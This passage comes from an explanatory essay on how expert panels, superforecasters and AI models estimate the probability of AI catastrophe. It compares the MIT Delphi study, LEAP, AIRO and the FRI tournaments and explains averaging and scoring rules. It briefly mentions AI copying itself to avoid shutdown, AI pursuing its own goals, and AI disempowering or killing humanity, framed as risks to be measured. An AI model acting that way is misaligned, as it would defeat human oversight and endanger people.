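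An expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would deviate at least as far from the expected pattern by chance. An expert whose four intervals contain 2, 8, 9 and 1 of the true answers scores 0.83. An overconfident expert whose intervals contain 5 each scores about 0.0001, because half the answers lie outside ranges that should contain 90% of them. The organiser multiplies this score by another that rewards narrow ranges. Even if the second expert scores twice as high for narrowness, the first gets more than 99.9% of their combined weight. Many organisers also set a cut-off below which an expert gets no weight.

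### Which method performs better

*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed experiments with answers that researchers could check. Delphi panels were more accurate than a simple average of answers from people who never interacted in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Compared with ordinary group discussion, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other structured procedures.

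IDEA has a smaller but encouraging record. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) compared forecasts of 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef, made by 76 people in eight groups, with what actually happened. The groups' pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than those of individuals, and discussion improved both.

In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) reanalysed 33 professional studies that had used the classical model. They set the experts' weights using 80% of the questions with known answers and tested the result on the rest. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies, on a measure that combines calibration with the narrowness of the estimated ranges. The advantage came from narrower ranges, since the equally weighted panels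 were somewhat better calibrated. The test was not independent, because Cooke developed the classical model.

Researchers have rarely compared the three methods directly, and an organiser doesn't have to choose just one. A panel can follow IDEA and also answer Cooke's test questions. The hospital group could ask how many flaws attackers exploited last quarter, or how long the median hospital outage lasted. For a catastrophe that has never happened, test questions have to come from related subjects. They can reveal an expert who is overconfident about everything, but a good score on questions about exploited flaws is weak evidence that the expert can judge how likely an event that kills a million people is.

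### The MIT Delphi study

The largest expert panel on AI risks so far is the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, which ran from September to November 2025. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries. Each had at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial contributions to AI risk research. Nearly half of those who named an employer worked at universities, and nine people worked at companies developing the most advanced AI.

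Each expert rated only the risk subdomains they claimed to know about. Experts made 2,296 such claims across the 24 subdomains, an average of more than eight per expert.

For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among the five levels of the study's severity scale, according to how likely each level of harm was by September 2030. One expert might give 5 points to negligible harm, 10 to minor, 35 to substantial, 30 to severe and 20 to catastrophic. This expert would be assigning a 20% chance to catastrophic harm, and numbering the levels from 1 to 5 and weighting them by their points gives a mean severity of 3.5. Saeri and colleagues preferred this to asking for a single level, which would have hidden how unsure each expert was. The experts rated each risk under two scenarios, "business as usual" and "pragmatic mitigations".

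In later rounds, the experts saw charts of the panel's answers, the anonymous comments, and AI-written summaries of those comments, and could then revise their answers. The survey filled in each person's earlier answers automatically, which saved effort but also made it easy to change nothing. The summaries could also mislead. One summary included the phrase "skepticism dominates" about whether mitigations would prevent AI from pursuing its own goals. It was based on a dozen comments, but an expert in a hurry could easily have taken it as the view of the whole panel.

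Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds. The five risks with the highest mean severity had these average probabilities of catastrophic harm:

| Risk | Experts claiming the field | Business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
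| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). No risk fell below 5%.

The count of 18 is uncertain because the interval for false information extends below 10%, and Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks across that threshold. The top five risks are also nearly tied, with mean severities from 3.44 to 3.49. These five are not the most likely catastrophes, although Axios implied they were. AI misalignment had a catastrophic probability of about 17%, well above that of false information.

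### What the intervals cover

The interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities describes how much the panel's average might have changed if the researchers had drawn a different set of similar experts. Individual answers varied far more than this range. For 120 experts, an interval that wide implies a standard deviation of about 26 points, which is roughly how far a typical answer lay from the mean.

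Nobody can answer below 0%, so a spread of 26 points around a mean of 21.5% almost certainly means that many experts gave low answers and a minority gave very high ones. Saeri and colleagues confirm that, after three rounds, the experts still "diverge sharply" on the probability of catastrophe, the figure that made the headlines.

Some of those headlines got the figure wrong. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) reported that "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities". One in five was the average probability the experts gave for catastrophic harm from such capabilities, not the share of experts who think AI could develop them. Many of the experts think the capabilities already exist. The mistake is easy to make, since even the project's own page of charts, MIT's *Severity & Concern*, describes its bars as "the percentage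 who chose Catastrophic", although the experts could spread their points across several answers.

### Who answered, and about what

The researchers could track responses for two of their four recruitment channels. They invited 826 people through those two, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. About 109 other panellists came through a public sign-up form and professional networks, where nobody knows how many people saw the invitation but did not respond.

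A low response rate biases the results if the people who decline would have answered differently from those who take part. Saeri and colleagues suspect this happened, since people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The effect could be large. If the other 80% of invitees would have averaged 10% for dangerous capabilities, the average for everyone invited would be about 12% instead of 21.5%.

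The researchers let experts rate only their own fields because telling 24 technical subjects apart takes specialist knowledge. This may skew the ratings in the same direction, since someone who considers a danger imaginary is unlikely to spend a career on it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the organisers of a large survey of AI researchers avoided this problem by choosing at random who answered each question.

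The MIT study offers a partial check on its specialists' ratings. All 272 experts saw all 24 risks and picked up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks were picked most often, by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralization at 23.5%, which matches the specialists' ratings fairly well. Dangerous capabilities tied for fourth at 21.6%. Overreliance on AI came eighth, though its specialists' ratings had placed it 20th for severity. If the experts had picked at random, each risk would have been on at most 12.5% of the lists, so even the most popular choice was only about twice as common as chance. It would have been a better check to ask some experts to rate the catastrophic probability of risks outside their fields.

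Saeri and colleagues left "pragmatic mitigations" vague both to avoid anchoring and because they feared that a detailed package would build in policy forecasts that experts might reasonably dispute. The six people who tested the survey understood the phrase as realistic near-term measures, but the panellists' written comments show more variety. One panellist assumed mandatory tests before release and controls on computing power. Another expected much of the benefit to come from slowing AI progress. A third objected to the words "cost-effective" in the definition, arguing that nuclear engineers don't economise on safety.

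The fall from 21.5% to 12% therefore doesn't measure the effect of any policy a legislature could pass. Risks with high starting figures also had more room to fall. One panellist noticed that the reduction for overreliance on AI was about five points and wondered whether people were just subtracting a round number.

At least one expert read the $100 billion threshold for catastrophe as a running total. Comments in several sections treat it as $20 billion a year for five years, though one panellist may have written them all. One comment says that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than that. Anyone who believes this should put the chance of catastrophe near 100%, even if they expect cybercrime to get no worse. If 10 of the 84 experts on weapons and cyberattacks had given estimates near 100%, the other 74 would have averaged only about 10%.

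Vasco Grilo raised a related objection when Slattery (2026), one of the researchers, announced the results on the Effective Altruism Forum in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*. Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk instead of just AI. If they would hardly change, AI may not have increased the danger, only become associated with it by being part of everything. The study has no estimates for a world without AI, so readers can't answer this question from its results. A future panel could address it by estimating the same harms for a world where AI stays at its present level.

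The panellists specialise in AI risk, but the researchers knowingly did not select them for forecasting accuracy, and list this first among the study's limits. Another panel of experts put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at just 0.3%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), though differences in definition could explain part of the gap between the two panels' estimates. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) presents anonymity as a way to limit the influence of the experts' own interests, but it also means that no panellist will be publicly linked to a forecast that proves wrong in 2030.

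In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities carry no authority by themselves and that people should ask for the evidence. The MIT study offers more evidence than a bare p(doom) because the researchers published a selection of the experts' reasons, so readers can see that some are weak. The study's ranking of broad concerns deserves more trust than its percentages, since a general tendency to answer too high would raise the estimates for every risk and so affect their order less.

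### How the averaging rule changes the headline

Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 12.6% and the median, the middle answer, is 2%.

A third rule takes the geometric mean of the experts' odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 10% chance is odds of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Multiplying the five experts' odds together and taking the fifth root gives 0.0297. Dividing that by 1.0297 converts it to a probability of about 2.9%.

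An honest press officer could thus report a risk of one in eight or one in fifty from the same five answers. The rules also react differently when one expert becomes more extreme:

| Rule | Original answers | 50% becomes 90% | 0.1% becomes one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.6% | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.9% | 4.4% | 0.7% |

The mean is defensible when the experts hold competing views of the world, one of them is right, and nobody can tell which. If each view has a one-in-five chance of being right, the overall probability is exactly the mean. The mean also suits a calculation of expected losses, where ignoring a small chance of disaster would be a serious mistake. However, the highest answers dominate it. The expert who said 50% contributes 10 of the 12.6 percentage points, so the case for the mean depends on taking that estimate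 seriously.

The median better describes what a typical panellist thinks. It also protects the result against typing errors, misread questions and people who exaggerate to influence policy, so an organiser who suspects that several experts have misunderstood the threshold has good reason to prefer it. But if the expert who answered 50% knows something the others don't, using the median discards that information.

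The geometric mean of odds makes most sense when each expert has seen different evidence and none is badly confused. It treats new evidence consistently. If all five learn a fact that doubles their odds, the combined odds double too, whereas the odds implied by the mean rise by only 54%. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested a version that pushes the result further from 50%. It beat several common rules on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people.

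Those events were far less unusual than an AI catastrophe, and the rule is too sensitive to tiny probabilities. An expert who answers one in a million may mean only "very unlikely", yet that answer cuts the result by three-quarters. A single answer of zero makes the result zero, whatever the other experts say. Organisers usually prevent this by setting a minimum answer, but their choice of minimum can also affect the result.

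Saeri and colleagues reported means. These suit their design in one respect, because when each expert's five answers add up to 100 points, the means do too, while the medians usually don't. But the experts' answers were so lopsided that the median for dangerous capabilities is probably well below the mean of 21.5%, and fewer than 18 risks might reach 10% if medians were used. The data are public, so anyone can check. A panel's organiser can avoid much of the argument by choosing how to combine the estimates before seeing them, and by publishing every expert's estimate beside the combined figure.

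## Using forecasters and AI models, and why published figures differ

Saeri and colleagues chose their panellists for their knowledge of AI risk rather than their forecasting record. An assessor can also ask superforecasters, generalists whose past forecasts have been unusually accurate. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). AI models are now good enough at short-term forecasting that some researchers put the same questions to them.

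### Scoring a forecast

Most forecasting tournaments use the Brier score. Each outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The forecaster's error is the gap between that number and the stated probability, and the Brier score is the average of the squared errors, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to a strike, 30% to an election upset and 10% to a bank failure, and only the strike happens. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, which average about 0.047. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

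Because of the squaring, forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if they say 70%, and a worse score of 0.25 if they say 90%.

Forecasts of rare events are harder to score. If events of some kind happen 1% of the time, a forecaster who always says 0.1% will score worse on average than one who always says 1%, but only by 0.00008 per question. It would take roughly 2,000 such questions to distinguish that difference from luck.

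A forecast about 2050 can't get its final score until then, long after most of the decisions that depend on it. A forecast about extinction can be scored only if people survive, so a forecaster who answered 0% will have a perfect score on every extinction forecast that is ever scored, however large the risk was.

Tournament organisers have tried a substitute called reciprocal scoring, which also scores participants on how well they predict each other's answers. This gives people a reason to think hard about a distant question, but it rewards them for knowing the group, and the whole group can be wrong. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results of the largest tournament to use it, says that good reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds for long-range ones.

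### The 2022 tournament

That tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters, made forecasts, discussed them in teams, and wrote out their reasons, with prizes for good ones. These were the median answers about AI:

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
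|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| The same: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| The same: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity was 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but less than six times for 2100, so they disagreed partly about timing. Teams that argued for low figures pointed to the difficulty of killing people in remote places and said that humans would probably defend themselves. Teams that argued for high figures replied that AI could use many methods, from engineered diseases to attacks on supply chains, and would need to succeed only once.

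Some of the low estimates also reflected doubt that advanced AI would arrive. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when told to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. Experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%.

The people with the best reciprocal scores were less worried than the others. Among AI experts, the top fifth, only five people, put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 3% instead of 12%. Superforecasters scored better than experts on this measure because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together, so their higher scores may reflect familiarity with each other's views more than insight.

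The superforecasters gave AI risk a low probability but didn't dismiss it. When the institute asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent human extinction, both gave the largest share to AI risk.

The institute also surveyed the public and found that the answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. The median answer from 912 college graduates was a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "1 in X", after showing them examples such as the lifetime chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000). The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

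The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which mattered more. A percentage scale probably pushes answers up, since few people think of writing 0.00001%, while a list of rare events probably pushes them down. Experts with settled views and superforecasters used to handling probabilities may be less susceptible, but even a much smaller effect, say a factor of ten, would be enough to change a headline. An assessor can guard against this by asking half the panel in each format.

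### LEAP's forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), now answers similar questions. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the panel includes more than 300 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, and it will run until 2028. Its ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was about major risks.

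The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts at this low threshold, although they had been much less worried than experts in 2022. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

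Assuming such an event happens, experts gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these by 62% gives about 15% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. These figures are approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't give the exact median of the experts' combined answers.

Experts gave far lower probabilities for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The survey also asked them to assume either slow progress, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, or rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by then.

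| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario specified | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute says that risk is roughly five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is more than twelve times higher. The increase can't all be attributed to speed, because a world with rapid progress may also be one where governments chose not to regulate AI, and experts who imagined such a world would have raised their estimates for that reason too.

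LEAP also partly answers Vasco Grilo's question about how much of the danger AI adds. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a 4.2% chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2050, and a 2% chance of one from AI. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of this century's total risk to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

The institute first reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance. Readers noticed that the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario matched reality best, and the institute corrected its wording. The 23% is a predicted share of votes, so we can't infer from it how likely experts think the scenario is. Someone who expects a party to get 45% of the vote might give it a 10% or an 80% chance of winning the election, depending on how the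 other parties are doing.

### Four AI models as a panel

In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of forecasts made by AI models. It uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, with no more than one model from each family. The first four were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

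The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that the models make new forecasts every week. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The institute then takes the median.

On 10 September, the median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 figure is three times the LEAP experts' 2%.

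For 2050, the four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, and since neither of those is above 7.5%, neither can be below 4.5%. Three of the models were therefore fairly close together, and Opus 5 was far below them. With so few models, replacing one can change the median even if nothing has happened in the world, so a reader who sees the weekly figure jump should check whether the list of models has changed.

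AIRO also asks each model to forecast the top score on the capabilities index in six months, and then how the risk would change if the score reached the 75th percentile of that forecast. On that assumption, the estimated risk by 2030 was 1.42 times as high, or about 0.67%. This gives a rough idea of how much a surprisingly strong new model should change the estimate.

#### The case for trusting it

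AI models can answer hundreds of questions every week, which no human panel will do. Taking the median of several forecasts also makes sense. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, found that 86% of the winners in an autumn 2025 contest for forecasting bots combined several forecasts.

The main argument for using AI models is their accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, and others from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets. These questions often concern one-off events and depend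 more on judgment than on looking up data.

#### The case against

AIRO uses different systems from the ones that reached parity. Cassi's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for evidence on each, and combines several models' answers. AIRO's four models are newer and may be just as good, but ForecastBench's July results don't show that.

The human baseline is also old, because the superforecasters last answered in 2024. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that AI systems now answer different questions from the ones the superforecasters did, and that the statistical adjustment for difficulty adds uncertainty. New systems enter every two weeks, so one may also pass the superforecasters' mark by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it benefits if people keep trusting humans. But the institute acknowledges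 the baseline problem too, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls for a live competition across different time horizons, which would be a better test.

A more serious objection is that ForecastBench questions are very different from AIRO's. One example, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, is whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh will still hold a certain world record a month later. A model can answer that by checking how often such records fall. For the market questions, forecasters can see the current market price, and Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten it, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters. A forecaster could therefore do very well on those questions by copying the price,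 but there is no price with a comparable record for a catastrophe in 2050.

AIRO's models may also copy LEAP's published forecasts, which they can find when they search the web. If they do, agreement between AIRO and LEAP is weak evidence that both are right. The gap between 6% and 2% suggests that the models aren't simply repeating the experts, but it doesn't show which figure is better.

### Simulated Delphi panels

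*Scalable Delphi* instead tests having language models complete the rounds of a Delphi study. One model plays five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each gives an estimate with reasons, a model acting as organiser circulates an anonymous summary, and the simulated specialists revise their estimates.

The researchers first tried this on quantities they could check. They took published success rates of AI agents on three hacking benchmarks, hid one rate at a time, and had the panel estimate it from the others. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated at 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates, and the average error was about 5 percentage points. Guessing the average rate of the remaining agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation became negative on two of the three benchmarks.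 The panel had therefore been using information the models had about particular agents, as a human expert would, so it may do badly on subjects where little information exists.

The researchers then repeated three studies that had used human experts. In the malware study that followed the IDEA protocol, GPT-5.1's panel differed from one human panel by 5 points on average, while the two human panels differed from each other by almost 17.

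In SaferAI's ransomware study, the simulated panels matched the humans fairly well on probabilities but not on the number of attackers or attempts. Their estimates of ransom payments were also much too low. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000. The written reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, although the question was about victims who pay. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. The misreading makes an answer 70% too low, and 70% is also the largest gap SaferAI found between its own simulated experts and its human ones. The two figures could match by coincidence, but SaferAI could check by rerunning the question.

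The third study was about how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, the median estimate was about 65 millimetres from both models and 120 from the human experts. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. Estimates were generally least reliable for distant dates and large departures from known conditions, and forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100 involve both.

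The simulated specialists also varied less than their job titles suggest. In the ransomware study, two specialists played by the same model differed by an average of 2.4 points before discussion and 0.5 after it. The same specialist played by two different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 after. Having one model play more specialists therefore adds little independent judgment. AIRO's use of four models provides more, though two companies made all four.

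### Track records so far

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts had both badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

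The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The group median was clearly more accurate than a typical individual, which is a good reason to use panels.

In 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30%, and another quarter gave more than 81%. Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* puts the figure for 2030 at 20%.

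On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had resolved the Millennium Prize Problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). A second Millennium Prize Problem, the Riemann hypothesis, followed on 20 November. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge proved it working with Claude, in a proof that computers have checked.

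The 60% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16, which looks good. The 20% forecast for 2030 gets 0.64, which better reflects how surprised the experts should be, because they had put twice as much probability on the 2030s as on the years before. But a single outcome can't show that they are badly calibrated.

The result is more useful for comparing experts with each other. Someone who had found two experts equally credible, one forecasting 81% and the other 30%, should now favour the first by 81 to 30, or about 73% to 27%, which is a modest shift. The 2022 tournament's errors about AI support a shift in the same direction, but they are not separate pieces of evidence, because the same surge in language models caused most of them. Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses forecasts that models would reach about 90%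 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, where they in fact reached about 80%.

We can learn little from this about who is right about catastrophe. A forecaster can underestimate AI's mathematical ability and still be right that AI is unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity. In LEAP's conditional forecasts, the median expert's estimate for 2050 would rise from 2% to 5% if the events of 2026 convinced them that progress would certainly be rapid. That is a large increase, but 5% is still far below the figures of the most worried people. In the tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risk, so we can't identify the correct p(doom) by finding out who was best at predicting benchmarks.

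### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out whether people who disagree about AI risk could persuade each other. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how it brought together 11 concerned participants, all specialists, and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

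Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse of the population or economy lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result.

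The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. A yes would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations instead of theory, and a no would reassure the concerned. But the answer would be expected to narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical member of each group by only about 1.2 points. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a way to find better questions by having experts build small networks of linked forecasts.

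Progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux. Both groups thought very capable AI would probably arrive this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. This is another reason why a solved Millennium problem won't settle the argument.

The groups disagreed much more about how long AI would take to far surpass human abilities in every relevant field. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force that shapes the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to warnings. Their estimates were surprisingly close for the probability, over a thousand years,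 of a wider set of bad outcomes that included a large fall in population or very low well-being. The concerned group put it at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

These differences came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from cases where a more intelligent species arrived and others died out, as many large mammals did after humans spread across the continents. The concerned group was also readier to trust arguments with many steps. One reader of the report replied that they had little choice, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to argue from theory. That is a fair explanation of why they argue this way, but it doesn't make long arguments about the future more reliable.

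The study was small, and the organisers selected participants because they disagreed, so neither 20% nor 0.12% represents the views of experts or forecasters in general. It also took place three years before the events of 2026, and some participants may have changed their minds since.

### Reconciling the published figures

The figures below differ by a factor of more than 500, but few of them answer the same question.

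| Figure | Harm caused by AI | Deadline | Scenario | Statistic and panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 2050 | None specified | Median of LEAP experts |
| 21.5% | 1 million deaths, $100 billion or similar intangible harm, from dangerous capabilities | September 2030 | Business as usual | Mean of 120 specialists in the MIT Delphi study |
| 20% | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | None specified | Median of 11 concerned experts, 2023 |
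| Over 10% | Extinction | 2036 | Not stated | One person, Evan Hubinger |
| 6% | Death of a tenth of humanity | 2050 | None specified | Median of four AI models (AIRO) |
| 5% | Death of a tenth of humanity | 2050 | Rapid AI progress | Median of LEAP experts |
| 5% | Death of a tenth of humanity | 2050 | None specified | Median of 30 AI experts, 2022 |
| 2% | Death of a tenth of humanity | 2050 | None specified | Median of LEAP experts |
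| 0.73% | Death of a tenth of humanity | 2050 | None specified | Median of 88 superforecasters, 2022 |
| 0.47% | Death of a tenth of humanity | 2030 | None specified | Median of four AI models (AIRO) |
| 0.3% | Death of a tenth of humanity | 2030 | None specified | Median of LEAP experts |
| 0.12% | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | None specified | Median of 11 sceptics, 2023 |

LEAP's rows all come from the same panel, so they show how much each choice matters. Raising the threshold from 50 deaths or $100 billion to the deaths of a tenth of humanity lowers the 2050 figure from 62% to 2%. At that higher threshold, moving the deadline to 2030 lowers the figure to 0.3%, and assuming rapid progress raises the 2050 figure from 2% to 5%.

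Different thresholds for a catastrophe also explain most of the gap between the Delphi study's 21.5% and LEAP's 0.3% by 2030. LEAP's experts gave about 15% for 50 deaths or $100 billion by 2031, so they are much more worried than the 0.3% suggests. The remaining gap has several possible causes. The Delphi study reported a mean instead of a median, and some of its experts may have added up losses over five years. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* also counts intangible harms such as the collapse of privacy, which LEAP's threshold leaves out. But LEAP's lower death threshold should have raised its figure.

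Annual figures need converting before they go into such a table. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked about the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 alone. A hypothetical constant annual risk of 0.5% would amount to about 11% from 2027 to 2050.

Published figures depend heavily on who is surveyed and which scenario they are asked about. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the talk, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%, assuming AI development continues unimpeded. Differences between panels also make it risky to compare figures over time. AI experts gave 5% for 2050 in the 2022 tournament and 2% in LEAP's 2026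 survey, but these were different people, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts became less worried as AI improved.

Even specialists mix up definitions. When the institute launched AIRO, it cited Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" as a probability of human extinction.

Some disagreement remains after all these corrections. Hubinger's figure for extinction by 2036 is above 10%, so the figure for the death of at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 must also be above 10%, since it covers extinction and a longer period. That is more than five times the median LEAP expert's estimate and more than 13 times the 2022 superforecasters'. AIRO's models and the LEAP experts differ threefold on nearly the same question. The widest gap, about 170 to 1, is between the two 2023 groups, although they answered the same question and both expected AI to outperform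 humans in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond human abilities, what it would do then, and how well people could stop it.

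## Whether a probability for an unprecedented event means anything

The sceptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 experiment argued for eight weeks, and their estimates remained apart by a factor of about 170. One explanation is that nobody has any basis for such an estimate. Critics of Hubinger's 10% made this point in September 2026, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made the most careful case for it in 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

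### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

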